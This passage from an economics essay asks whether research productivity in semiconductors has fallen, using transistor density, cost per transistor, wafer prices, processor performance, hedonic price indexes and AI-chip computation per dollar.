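Even a good estimate of r over several decades may not describe chip research now. Suppose the slowing metric's growth rate fell in a straight line from 50 percent to 5 percent. It would average 27.5 percent a year, which gives a growth ratio of 4.0 for the whole period, but the ratio at the end would be 0.7. The average is so much higher because 12 of the metric's 17 doublings would have happened in the first half of the period.

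Bloom and colleagues calculate β for chips by dividing the yearly decline in research productivity by the metric's average growth rate, which gives another value of r. A 180-fold fall is about 12 percent a year, so β is 0.44 and r is 2.3. All three calculations would agree if the metric grew steadily, but here they give r values of 4.0, 2.3 and 0.7, which fall on both sides of the threshold.

Whether the latest ratio is the right one depends on why growth slowed. One possibility is that r was low all along and the metric started out growing faster than its research effort could sustain. In that case, with λ at 1, the true r would be about 0.7 throughout and the average ratio would be 1.25, and the metric's growth rate would have dropped from 50 percent to about 13 percent within the first five years and then levelled off. A decline spread evenly over 43 years would instead suggest that β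 had risen, perhaps because engineers were getting close to a physical limit, and that r had been higher in the past.

For a forecast, r over the next few doublings matters more than the average since 1971. But a delayed product, a jump in research budgets or a change in chip prices can easily distort a ratio taken from the last few years. A longer period smooths these out, but it includes years when research may have been much more productive than it is now.

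## What do transistor density and cost per transistor show?

Transistor density and cost per transistor reflect the manufacturing process more directly than the number of transistors per chip does. Density grew 24 to 35 percent a year in the 2000s and early 2010s, depending on how it is measured, and its growth has since slowed a great deal. Cost per transistor fell until about 2012, and people in the industry have disagreed since then about whether it is still falling.

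### Bigger chips and denser chips

Apple's phone processors give a clear view of density because some of them are almost exactly the same size. The A8 of 2014 had 2 billion transistors on 89 mm², by a count that a contributor posted on SemiWiki, a forum for chip engineers. The A14 of 2020 had 11.8 billion on about 88 mm², according to Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, a technical analysis of TSMC's 5 nanometre process. Density therefore rose from 22 million to 134 million transistors per square millimetre, or about 30 percent a year. (This and the other growth rates below are continuous, like Bloom and colleagues' 35 percent.)

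NVIDIA's H100 and the A14 come from the same process family. The H100 has nearly seven times as many transistors because its die is nine times as large, but it is about a quarter less dense. Dies cannot get much larger than the H100's, since a lithography machine can only expose about 858 mm² at once. NVIDIA's B200 got around this limit by joining two dies of 104 billion transistors each in one package, which doubled the transistor count without increasing density.

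*Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) finds the same pattern across many graphics processors. Their transistor counts grew mainly because density increased, and secondarily because dies got larger. Density alone had not kept up with Moore's law.

### What goes into a density figure

Node names used to be a fair guide to density. Each was about 0.7 times the one before (90, 65, 45, 32), because shrinking a circuit to 0.7 of its length and width halves its area. In *Let's clear up the node naming mess* (2017), Intel's Bohr complained that some companies had kept moving to the next name in the sequence with little or no gain in density, though Intel had an interest in saying so. *10 nm technology leadership* (2017), a presentation by Intel's Mistry, put Intel's 10 nanometre process at 101 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's "7 nanometre" process, N7,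 has about 91 million.

Bohr wanted every manufacturer to report density by one formula, based on two circuits that appear in nearly every chip:

logic density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a flip-flop ÷ its area)

A NAND gate is a circuit with four transistors, and a flip-flop, which stores one bit, has about 32. Angstronomics applied the formula to TSMC's N5 process using electron microscope images of an Apple chip. The circuits sit in rows 210 nanometres high, and the transistor gates repeat every 51 nanometres. A NAND gate is three of these spacings wide, which gives 124 million transistors per square millimetre, and the flip-flop is 19 wide, which gives 157 million. The weighted average is 138 million.

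Until then most people had believed that N5 had 171 million transistors per square millimeter. TSMC had said only that N5 was about 1.8 times as dense as N7, and journalists had multiplied N7's density by that ratio. But TSMC had based the ratio on one processor core, and designers can make a core smaller by letting it run slower, so the company had some freedom over which versions to compare. Bohr's formula gives a ratio of 1.52. Angstronomics accepts the formula's result because it matches the average density of real phone chips.

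The inflated figure can make the later slowdown look too abrupt. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) contrasts a 30 percent gain for TSMC's N3E with gains of 74 to 88 percent at earlier nodes. Dividing the mistaken 171 for N5 by N7's 91 gives the 88 percent. The 30 percent is not directly comparable, because it describes a whole chip that is half logic, with memory and analogue circuits making up the other half. By Bohr's formula, N5 was 52 percent denser than N7 and N3E was 56 percent denser than N5, although N3E took three years to arrive and N5 took two.

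Even a correct peak figure describes only the densest circuits a process offers. N5 also has a larger, faster type of circuit with a density of 92 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the H100's average of 98 million. Analysts also don't all calculate the peak in the same way. For N2, TSMC's 2 nanometre process, a SemiWiki contributor gets 237 million from Bohr's formula, while the analysis firm TechInsights estimates 313 million, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's (2025) summary of its report. Comparing that 313 million with Angstronomics' 215 million for N3E gives a gain of 46 percent, whereas TSMC's *Transistor Structure* reports a gain in chip density of just over 15 percent.

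### Density by node

The table uses Bohr's formula throughout. The Intel figures come from Mistry and the TSMC figures from Angstronomics, except for N2, which comes from the SemiWiki calculation. The dates are accurate only to within about a year, so the growth rates are rough.

| Process | Volume production | Million transistors per mm² | Growth per year since the maker's previous node |
|---|---|---|---|
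| Intel 45 nm | 2007 | 3.3 | |
| Intel 32 nm | 2009 | 7.5 | 41% |
| Intel 22 nm | 2011 | 15.3 | 36% |
| Intel 14 nm | 2014 | 37.5 | 30% |
| Intel 10 nm | 2019 | 100.8 | 20% |
| TSMC N7 | 2018 | 91 | |
| TSMC N5 | 2020 | 138 | 21% |
| TSMC N3E | 2023 | 215 | 15% |
| TSMC N2 | 2025 | 237 | 5% |

Intel's logic density grew by 35 percent a year between 2007 and 2014, the same rate Bloom and colleagues assumed for transistor counts. Intel then planned an unusually large step to 10 nanometres for 2017 and delivered it about two years late. TSMC's density grew by about 14 percent a year from 2018 to 2025. In the last step it grew by only 5 percent a year, or 7 percent using TSMC's own figure of 15 percent for the whole step, and either rate is by far the slowest in the table.

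Even when progress was fast, the density of whole processors grew less than these figures suggest. Mistry shows that a processor filling 100 mm² at 45 nanometres would fill 7.6 mm² at 10 nanometres, making it 13 times as dense, while its logic became 31 times as dense. The difference arises partly because on-chip memory cells have shrunk more slowly than logic. Lammers reports only 19 percent more memory per square millimetre on N2 than on N5. From 45 to 14 nanometres, the whole processor's density grew by about 25 percent a year. Intel's figures for average transistor area, which Flamm (2021) reproduces in *Measuring Moore's Law*, imply similar growth of 24 percent a year from 2002 to 2012.

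Density growth has slowed because the spacing between gates, one of the two dimensions that determine density, has almost stopped shrinking. It was 57 nanometres on N7 and is 48 on both N3E and N2. Engineers have mostly saved space by shortening the rows of circuits, from 240 nanometres to 130. They did this partly by giving each transistor fewer of the upright silicon fins that carry its current. But the wires above the transistors also have to fit, and Angstronomics regards them as the main obstacle to further shrinking.

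N2 was also a cautious first attempt at a new kind of transistor, and TSMC designed it more for power and speed than for density. It uses 30 percent less power than its predecessor at the same speed, but a density series doesn't count that improvement as research output. TSMC advertises that a later node, planned for 2028, will have over 20 percent higher logic density than N2, or about 6 percent a year.

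### From density to cost

To get from density to cost, one also needs the cost of a wafer and the yield:

cost per transistor = wafer cost ÷ (dies per wafer × yield × transistors per die)

If die size stays the same, so does the number of dies on a wafer, and cost per transistor falls only when density times yield grows faster than the cost of the wafer, as it did for decades. Flamm explains that processing got more expensive with each node, but periodic moves to larger wafers brought the cost per square millimetre back down. The last such move was to 300 mm wafers in about 2002. Intel expected 450 mm wafers by its 22 nanometre node, but the industry never adopted them.

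*Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives 2020 prices of $9,346 for a 7 nanometre wafer and $16,988 for a 5 nanometre one, an increase of 82 percent. It prices one large chip at $233 at 7 nanometres and $238 at 5. Dividing wafer prices by chip prices gives about 40 chips per wafer at 7 nanometres and 71 at 5, or 1.8 times as many. Density and wafer price rose by about the same proportion, so the cost per transistor hardly changed.

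That 1.8 is the gain TSMC advertised, but real chips gained less. NVIDIA made its A100 on a 7 nanometre process and its H100 on a 5 nanometre process, with dies of nearly the same size. The table's figures use CSET's wafer prices and, for both chips, the 60 percent yield from the earlier H100 estimate.

| | A100 (7 nm) | H100 (5 nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Dies per wafer | 60 | 60 |
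| Yield | 60% | 60% |
| Transistors per die | 54.2 billion | 80 billion |
| Cost per billion transistors | $4.79 | $5.90 |

Density rose by about half, and the cost per transistor rose by 23 percent. The cost would have stayed flat if the newer wafer had been priced at about $13,800, and the actual price may have been close to that. The cost analyst Scotten Jones (2020) argues in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* that CSET's method makes old nodes look too cheap and 5 nanometres too expensive. So even for a pair of well-known chips, whether the cost per transistor rose or fell depends on which wafer price estimate is used.

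### Has cost per transistor stopped falling?

Intel said in the mid-2010s that it had not. Holt (2016), in *Moore's Law*, a lecture by the head of Intel's manufacturing group, acknowledges that the cost of each square millimetre had begun to rise faster, but says that larger gains in density were making up for it. Flamm read the numbers off a chart that Holt had shown investors, on which each quantity starts at 1:

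| Intel node | First product | Wafer cost per mm² | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2002 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 nm | 2004 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 45 nm | 2008 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 32 nm | 2010 | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

On these figures, the number of transistors per dollar grew by about 18 percent a year. But area per transistor shrinks by the same 38 percent at each of the first five steps, so Flamm suspects that Intel drew a trend line instead of averaging real production data. A SemiWiki writer also questioned how cost could fall in a straight line down to 10 nanometres when the later nodes needed extra passes through the lithography machines. When Intel forecast in 2017 that the decline would continue for three more nodes, EEJournal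 (2017) pointed out that Intel's graphs had no scale on the vertical axis.

Companies that buy from foundries had a different experience. NVIDIA, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom complained publicly that after the 28 nanometre node, which entered production in about 2011, their costs stopped falling as they used to. NVIDIA and AMD skipped the next node and kept making graphics chips at 28 nanometres until 2016. That seems to me better evidence than the complaints, which were easy to make and might have won them a discount. A marketing director at Samsung, which sells foundry services and had little reason to exaggerate its costs, also said that its 14 nanometre transistors cost more than the previous ones.

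Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops 3D chips as an alternative to shrinking transistors, argued in 2014 that transistors would stop getting cheaper after 28 nanometres. At the International Electron Devices Meeting in December 2023, Google's Milind Shah presented a chart that supported this and said the cost per transistor had stayed flat from one generation to the next. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* interprets the chart as showing a slight increase since 2012.

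These figures are not adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose by about a third between 2012 and 2023, so a transistor whose dollar price stayed the same became about a quarter cheaper in real terms, a small improvement of about 2.6 percent a year.

Most analysts who have estimated costs for the newest nodes find that the flat period has ended or is about to. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, estimated that N3E wafers would cost about 35 percent more than N5 wafers. A design using only the densest logic would gain 56 percent in density, making its transistors about 14 percent cheaper. A typical chip would gain only 30 percent, so its transistors would cost about the same or slightly more. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, models a large AI chip and gets about $5.40 per billion transistors on N5, close to the H100 figure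 above, and about $11 on A16, the successor to N2. Bajarin treats the $11 as the middle of a wide range and is more confident that the cost rises than in the exact figure. A factory for N2 or A16 costs almost twice as much as an N5 factory of the same capacity and can reuse much less of the older equipment.

### Wafer prices in 2025 and 2026

N2's effect on the cost per transistor is uncertain because reports of its wafer price conflict. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, relayed a figure 66 percent above the price of a 3 nanometre wafer. With a density gain of 15 percent, each transistor would cost 44 percent more. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, doubted that anyone would pay $30,000 and expected a lower price. PhoneArena then reported that N2 wafers would cost $22,000 to $24,000, only 10 to 20 percent more than 3 nanometre wafers. At those prices,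 the cost per transistor would stay within about 4 percent of its 3 nanometre level.

By August 2026 the two accounts had partly converged. 董 reports in *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* that N2 wafers start at $30,000 and cost 10 to 20 percent more than N3 wafers, which implies that an N3 wafer now costs at least $25,000. In early 2025, Scotten Jones had put the price thousands of dollars below $20,000. If all these reports are right, N2 looks reasonably priced beside N3 mainly because N3 has become so much more expensive. But they may not all be right, because 董 reports N3 price rises of at most 15 percent, which are too small to explain the difference.

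*TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to raise prices again in 2027, by 5 to 10 percent for advanced nodes and by a further 10 to 15 percent for customers who want extra capacity for high-performance chips. *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that chip designers in Taiwan had begun to receive notices of higher prices by November.

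### Why price and production cost disagree

When TSMC raises the price of an N5 wafer by 10 percent, every transistor on it costs the buyer 10 percent more, even though the technology is no worse. TSMC takes about 73 percent of the world's foundry revenue, and Apple and NVIDIA have reserved nearly all of its N2 and N3 capacity. A fully competitive market would force TSMC to cut its prices by as much as it saves in production, but the company is under no such pressure at the moment.

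Cost per transistor also depends on the age of the factory. TSMC spreads the cost of its equipment over five years. Scotten Jones calculates that a wafer's production cost drops by more than half after that, and that foundries keep part of the saving. Suppose a wafer on the old node cost $6,000 to make at first and costs $3,000 now that the equipment is paid off, while one on the new node costs $10,000 and holds 1.8 times as many transistors. The new node's cost per transistor is 7 percent lower than the old node's was at first, but 85 percent higher than the old node's is now.

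Some of the disagreement therefore arises because the estimates measure different quantities. Intel made its own chips and reported what they cost to produce, whereas Google and NVIDIA pay a foundry's price. Some estimates also include the customer's cost of designing a chip. Flamm, citing the research firm Gartner, puts this at under $30 million for an advanced chip in 2004 and $270 million in 2014. Design adds little to the cost of each chip when a product sells hundreds of millions of units, but in a small production run it may outweigh any saving on silicon.

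Production cost is a better metric than price for judging research, because the price includes the foundry's margin, which pays for its own R&D. If price is the metric, a rise in research spending counts both as extra effort and, by raising the price, as slower progress. But outsiders can observe prices more easily than costs, and most cost figures come from models that analysts sell.

### What this does to research productivity

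For the years up to 2014, density gives a result close to the familiar one. According to Flamm, new nodes halved the area of a transistor every three years until the mid-1990s and every two years after that, so density grew 23 and then 35 percent a year. Because growth sped up, research productivity would have fallen about 12-fold instead of 18-fold. In Intel's figures for average transistor area, density grew only 24 percent a year after 2002, which makes the fall about 17-fold. Density also gives lower returns to research, with an r of 3.5 compared with about 5 for transistor counts. Intel's figures for cost per transistor give an r of 2.7.

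If research effort has kept growing at 6.8 percent a year since 2014, by 2025 it was 38 times its 1971 level. With density growing 14 percent a year, down from 23 percent in the 1970s, research productivity would then have fallen about 60-fold. The step from N3E to N2 alone would imply a fall of between 125-fold and 175-fold, but it is a poor guide because N2's designers had priorities other than density.

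Research productivity falls much more when the metric is transistors per dollar. If growth went from 23 percent a year to the 2.6 percent that a flat dollar price per transistor implies after inflation, research productivity had fallen about 340-fold by 2025. Without the inflation adjustment, growth and research productivity are both zero. If Bajarin is right that transistors are becoming more expensive, research productivity is negative, which the idea production function does not allow because it assumes that progress can slow but never reverse. A negative result would mean that something besides research is affecting the metric, such as the price of factories or TSMC's bargaining power.

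## What do processor performance and quality-adjusted prices show?

People buy processors to run programs, so progress could also be measured by how fast a processor runs them, or by what a given speed costs. Speed has grown more slowly since about 2004, so research productivity falls more when output is measured by speed than by transistor counts. Economists disagree much more about price. Their estimates of the annual fall in the quality-adjusted price of Intel's desktop processors in the early 2010s range from about 4 percent to 45 percent.

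### Why smaller transistors stopped making processors faster

Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors made processors faster, as Dennard scaling predicted. In Flamm's figures for one new node, each transistor takes up half the area, uses half the power and switches in 30 percent less time, so the processor's clock can run about 40 percent faster. A manufacturer could therefore fit twice as many transistors on a chip of the same size and run them at this higher speed without the chip getting hotter.

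This stopped working in about 2004, because faster clocks needed disproportionately more power and ordinary cooling could not remove the heat. Intel's clock speeds stalled at around 4 gigahertz, or four billion ticks a second.

Transistors kept shrinking on schedule, however. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) calculate that Intel moved to a new node every 1.9 years on average, both in the decade before 2004 and in the decade after. Intel used the extra transistors to improve its designs and to put several processors, called cores, on each chip. But extra cores only speed up a program that can divide its work among them. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make the program more than ten times as fast. Heat also limits the gain from extra cores, since a chip may have to slow its clock or leave some cores idle to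 avoid overheating.

### How much performance growth slowed

The usual evidence on processor speed comes from SPEC, a non-profit organisation that publishes standard sets of test programs. Its integer tests include compressing video, and its floating-point tests include predicting the weather. Flamm used the published scores to estimate how fast Intel's desktop processors improved. The rates in the table are compounded annually.

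| Period | One integer task | One floating-point task | Several integer tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% | 64% | 62% |
| 2000–2004 | 33% | 34% | 47% |
| 2005–2012 | 17% | 25% | 25% |
| 2013–2016 | 17% | 24% | 24% |

The first column is the closest to single-thread performance, the speed at which a processor works through one sequence of instructions. It may still overstate this speed for later chips, because the software that prepares the tests can sometimes spread one task over several cores.

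Processor performance on one integer task grew at a continuously compounded rate of 46 percent a year in the late 1990s but only 16 percent in 2013–2016, a slowdown by a factor of 2.9. The midpoints of those periods are about 17 years apart, and research effort growing at 6.8 percent a year would have risen 3.2-fold in that time. Research productivity, which is growth divided by research effort, therefore fell about nine-fold by this metric, compared with 3.2-fold for a transistor count that kept growing steadily. The fall is about seven-fold when performance is measured on several tasks at once, which gives the extra cores more credit.

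The change over the whole period since 1971 is less certain. If performance was already growing by 46 percent a year in 1971, the 18-fold fall becomes a 53-fold one. But new nodes arrived more slowly before the mid-1990s, so performance may have grown more slowly too, which would make the fall smaller than 53-fold.

### How a price index handles a better chip

A price index is meant to track the price of an unchanging product, which is difficult when the product improves every year. A matched-model index measures how each chip's price changes from one period to the next and averages those changes across chips. This works well if sellers cut the price of old chips when better ones arrive, because the cut reflects how much less the old chips are worth.

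A matched-model price index fails if the prices of old chips don't change when new ones are released. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives the example of Intel's i5-6400, released in 2015 at $182. Its 2017 replacement, the i5-7400, also cost $182 but had an 11 percent faster base clock. Buyers were getting more for their money, but a strict matched-model index would show no change because neither chip's own price had changed.

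A hedonic index instead estimates how price depends on quality and asks what a chip of given quality costs each year. Byrne and colleagues fit this equation to each pair of neighbouring years:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(SPEC score) + d × (0 in the first year, 1 in the second)

The coefficient b measures how much more a faster chip costs, and d measures how the price of a chip with a given score changed between the two years. For 2012 to 2013, for example, d was −0.25, so the price of a given level of performance fell by about 22 percent.

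### Why the official index nearly stopped falling

The US Producer Price Index for microprocessors, a matched-model index, fell by 48 percent a year between 2000 and 2004 but by only 6 percent a year between 2009 and 2013. Byrne and colleagues argue that much of this slowdown came from a change in Intel's price lists. Every desktop processor Intel introduced in 2000 or 2001 had a price cut within a year, compared with only about 20 percent of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. Intel may have stopped cutting the prices of older chips, or it may have given large customers discounts the lists did not show.

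They also make an argument that does not depend on any regression. The average list price of new chips fell by 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013, with no sign of a slowdown at the end. If quality-adjusted prices had stayed flat, list prices would have risen as chips improved. Quality-adjusted prices must therefore have fallen by more than 11 percent a year.

To estimate how much faster, Byrne and colleagues matched SPEC scores to the list prices of 177 Intel desktop processors. Their preferred index uses only prices from each chip's first year on sale, because later list prices might differ greatly from what customers paid.

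| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, first-year prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical features, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

The last row measures quality by clock speed, number of cores, memory and similar features instead of SPEC scores. Byrne and colleagues distrust this measure because it implies that chips did not improve between 2010 and 2013, although their SPEC scores were still rising.

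### Flamm's case for a real slowdown

Flamm agrees that Intel's list prices stopped moving but thinks the decline in quality-adjusted prices really did slow. His hedonic index uses monthly list prices and many chip features, including design family. It falls by about 50 percent a year from the end of 2001 to early 2004. The rate of decline is uneven over the next few years, including 35 percent a year from 2006 to 2009, and is only 3.5 percent a year from late 2010 to mid-2014.

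His main objection to Byrne and colleagues is that a SPEC score alone is not enough to describe a chip. Features such as memory and the number of cores affect a chip's production cost as well as its speed, so they can affect its price independently of its speed. In his hypothetical market, the true quality-adjusted price falls by $10, but a regression that controls only for speed estimates a fall of $75. This shows that the error can be large, but not that it was large for Intel.

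Sawyer and So (2018), in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*, tested the objection on real chips. Both worked on the official index at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They first reproduced Byrne and colleagues' result for 2009–2013, getting a fall of 45 percent a year, and then changed the measure of quality:

| Measure of quality | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|
| SPEC score for one task | 45% |
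| SPEC score for several tasks at once | 30% |
| Both scores and seven technical features | 9% |

Three Intel chips priced at $117, $339 and $999 have almost identical scores for running one task: 73, 71 and 72. The more expensive chips have more cores, and the three chips' scores for running several tasks at once are 132, 183 and 328. A regression that uses only the first score treats all three as about equally good. Byrne and colleagues reported that the two kinds of score gave very similar results, which is hard to reconcile with the drop from 45 to 30 percent.

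Sawyer and So also ran all 512 possible combinations of their nine controls. The estimated price fall averaged 14 percent a year, and the version with only the single-task score gave the steepest fall, which makes it an outlier. The average is not a good estimate either, because a quarter of the combinations leave out both performance scores.

Flamm's evidence from other kinds of chip does not depend on how one measures a processor's quality. The export price of Korean DRAM, the main type of computer memory, fell by 38 percent a year between 2005 and 2011 and then rose by about 2 percent a year until 2016. The annual decline in flash memory prices slowed from 27 percent to 13 percent. The quality-adjusted price of foundry wafers fell by 16 percent in 2005 and by 8 percent in 2010. This supports a real slowdown, although three firms had 80 to 90 percent of the DRAM market by 2011, so weaker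 competition could explain some of the change.

He also checked for hidden discounts by comparing list prices with what online shops charged for 163 Intel processors between 2000 and 2010. The relation between the two prices did not change after 2006. But retail sales are only about a fifth of Intel's volume, and the data end just before the years in which the indexes differ most.

### Which estimate is closer?

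Byrne and colleagues' 42 percent is probably too high as a measure of processor performance per dollar. Nearly half of the total fall between 2009 and 2013 happened from 2010 to 2011, when their index dropped by 64 percent. The result also depends heavily on the coefficient b, which averages about 2.7 in these years, so a chip that is 10 percent faster counts as having 29 percent more quality. Buyers may well pay that much more for the chip, but it does only 10 percent more work.

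A rough reconstruction shows the size of this effect. In continuously compounded terms, the index fell by 54 percent a year and the list prices of new chips by about 12 percent. The other 42 points are the growth in speed multiplied by 2.7, so speed must have grown by about 16 percent a year, close to Flamm's figure for one integer task. If 10 percent more speed had counted as 10 percent more quality, the index would have fallen by only 28 percent a year. That would lower the growth ratio (the metric's growth divided by the growth of research effort) from about 8 to about 4.

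The indexes with many technical features have the opposite problem. After clock speeds stalled, Intel gained much of its speed from better core designs. If a new design raises both SPEC scores by 10 percent but changes nothing else on Sawyer and So's list, including clock speed and the number of cores, the nine-control regression would show no improvement in three of their four pairs of years, because the coefficients on the two scores add up to slightly less than zero.

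Flamm's hedonic index has a similar weakness because it gives each design family its own price level. When a new family appears, the regression treats any difference between its price and the old family's as a difference in quality. After that, the index follows prices within each family, which hardly moved. The index therefore behaves much like a matched-model index. Flamm's matched-model index fell 2.3 percent a year after late 2010, compared with 3.5 percent for the hedonic index.

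A cruder comparison avoids these problems. Adams and Sawyer report average scores on PassMark, a test that rewards extra cores, for Intel processors on sale at a given price. Between early 2009 and late 2019, the average for chips priced from $200 to $299 rose from 3,484 to 11,221, or about 11 percent a year. Chips priced from $300 to $399 improved at the same rate. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and they include older chips still on sale, but they require no regression. Processors seem to have kept improving at a given price, though much more slowly than 42 percent a year. The growth ratio on this metric is about 1.6.

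The Bureau of Labor Statistics reached a similar figure. Sawyer and So developed a method that uses PassMark scores and chooses the other features afresh each quarter, and they found that quality-adjusted prices fell about 11 percent a year from 2009 to 2017. The Bureau adopted this method for desktop processors in January 2018 and also uses a hedonic model for server processors. Adams and Sawyer warn that the simple type of regression behind the desktop index may be more biased than the alternatives, though it gives steadier results when there are few chips to compare.

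### Total factor productivity in the chip industry

Another possible output metric is the total factor productivity (TFP) of the semiconductor industry. It should capture better designs as well as cheaper manufacturing, and its β would be easier to compare with the β for the whole economy than a β for transistors would be.

The difficulty is that output has to be adjusted for quality. Statisticians usually do this by dividing the industry's sales by a price index, which gives

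TFP growth = growth in sales − growth in the price index − growth in inputs

Any error in the price index therefore becomes an error in TFP. Suppose that processor makers' sales grow by 5 percent a year and their inputs by 3 percent. These two growth rates are invented, but the price changes in the table are the estimates for 2009–2013, converted to continuous rates before the subtraction.

| Price index | Yearly price change | TFP growth | Growth ratio |
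|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −6% | 8% | 1.2 |
| Sawyer and So, nine controls | −9% | 11% | 1.6 |
| Sawyer and So, score for several tasks | −30% | 38% | 5.5 |
| Byrne and colleagues, preferred index | −42% | 56% | 8.3 |

All four rows describe the same chips, factories and research. The measured fall in research productivity is just as sensitive to the choice of price index. With the official index, TFP growth in this example drops from 67 percent a year in 2000–2004 to 8 percent in 2009–2013, and research productivity falls about 15-fold in nine years. With Byrne and colleagues' index, TFP growth is the same in both periods, and research productivity falls only 1.8-fold because research effort rises by that factor.

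Processors made up about half of US semiconductor shipments in 2014, so if the price indexes for other chips were right, the error for the whole semiconductor industry would be about half as large as the error for processors.

One advantage of TFP over a price index alone is that changes in profit margins need not affect it. *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?* raises the possibility that some of the rapid fall in processor prices in the 1990s came from changes in Intel's profit margins, and Flamm reports that Intel set out to raise its margins after 2010. If Intel raises its prices by 10 percent and sells the same chips, its revenue and a correct price index both rise by 10 percent, so measured output does not change. Hidden discounts do lower measured output, because they reduce revenue without reducing a list-price index.

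### Is transistor count the most favourable metric?

Nintil argues that there is no need to settle disputes like these. Transistor count is the most optimistic metric available, because it has kept growing exponentially while other versions of Moore's law have slowed. If research productivity has fallen even by transistor count, it must also have fallen by single-thread performance and computations per dollar.

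This is right about single-thread performance, whose growth slowed while growth in transistor count did not. But it does not hold for a metric that has always grown slowly at a steady rate. Density, with its 12-fold fall up to 2014, is a mild exception.

Byrne and colleagues' index is a more serious problem for the argument. It fell as fast in 2009–2013 as in 2000–2004, so research productivity fell no more by this metric than by transistor count. It also implies an r of about 8 instead of 5, because it improved by 54 percent a year while transistor counts grew by 35 percent. If their index is right, transistor count is not the most favourable metric for r, though transistor count is more favourable than price for these years if the PassMark figures are closer to the truth.

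A clear counterexample would be a metric whose growth sped up while transistor count grew steadily. It would have to measure the best available chips in the same way throughout, and its faster growth could not come from thinner profit margins. AI accelerators are a candidate. Nintil's own comparison of AMD with Intel is a weaker one. AMD's processors became about six times as fast on a single-thread test between 2016 and 2020, while Intel's became 1.5 times as fast, although AMD's research spending had grown much less than Intel's since 1996. But AMD started far behind, and Nintil accepts that AMD may have benefited from what Intel had already learned.

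Measured research productivity falls unless the output metric's growth rate rises as fast as research effort, so even a metric that speeds up can show a decline. Research effort grew about 2.4-fold between 2000 and 2013. The price in Byrne and colleagues' index was falling by 42 percent a year at the start of that period, so it would have had to be falling by 73 percent a year by the end to keep measured research productivity constant.

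## What do computation per dollar and per watt show for AI chips?

AI developers buy chips to do arithmetic, so FLOP per dollar is closer to what they pay for than a transistor count is. AI accelerators are also the likeliest place to find a metric whose growth sped up while transistor counts grew steadily. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with roughly 30 to 40 percent in its older series for AI chips, but much of the difference comes from changes in measurement. FLOP per watt has grown by about 40 percent a year for leading AI chips. (These rates and those below are compounded annually. As a continuous rate, 49 percent becomes 40.)

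### What a dollar bought between 2023 and 2025

Epoch AI combined quarterly sales estimates with prices and specifications for 24 accelerators from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon. For each quarter it calculated

performance per dollar = total bit-operations per second of the chips sold ÷ total spending on them

Bit-operations are peak operations multiplied by bit width, which is how Epoch AI usually adjusts for number format. Widely sold chips count more toward the result, and spending is in constant 2025 dollars.

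A dollar bought 560 billion bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 trillion in the last quarter of 2025. An exponential trend fitted to the 12 quarters gives growth of 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Without adjusting for inflation, growth is 45 percent a year. The adjustment raises the estimate because a 2023 dollar was worth more than a 2025 dollar, so it increases the prices of older chips relative to newer ones.

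Performance per dollar grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. The table gives each chip's performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. The spending shares come from Epoch AI's quarterly figures.

| Chip | Performance per dollar, late 2025 | Share of spending, mid-2024 | Share of spending, end of 2025 |
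|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 0.32 | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 70% | 1% |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 1.76 | 0% | 26% |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 2.33 | 0% | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | under 1% | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 0% | 3% |
| All others | 2.42 | 19% | 15% |

Google's TPU v6e has had the highest score in the data since it first appeared in late 2024, and that score has barely changed, so a series that tracked only the best chip would show almost no progress over the following year. The average score of purchased chips more than doubled in that time because buyers replaced H100s with Blackwell chips. The 49 percent therefore depends on how quickly buyers adopt better chips as well as on how quickly designers produce them.

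Computation per dollar also depends on things that have little to do with research. The H100's score rose from 0.80 to 1.00 over the three years because its price fell and inflation made each dollar worth less. Without the H20, which NVIDIA made slow enough to sell in China under American export rules, the average in mid-2024 would have been about 8 percent higher.

Three years is also a short period for measuring a trend, since it covers only one big changeover between chip generations. The 90 percent interval reflects how much the quarterly values scatter around the trend, but not the chance that the next changeover will bring a much larger or smaller gain.

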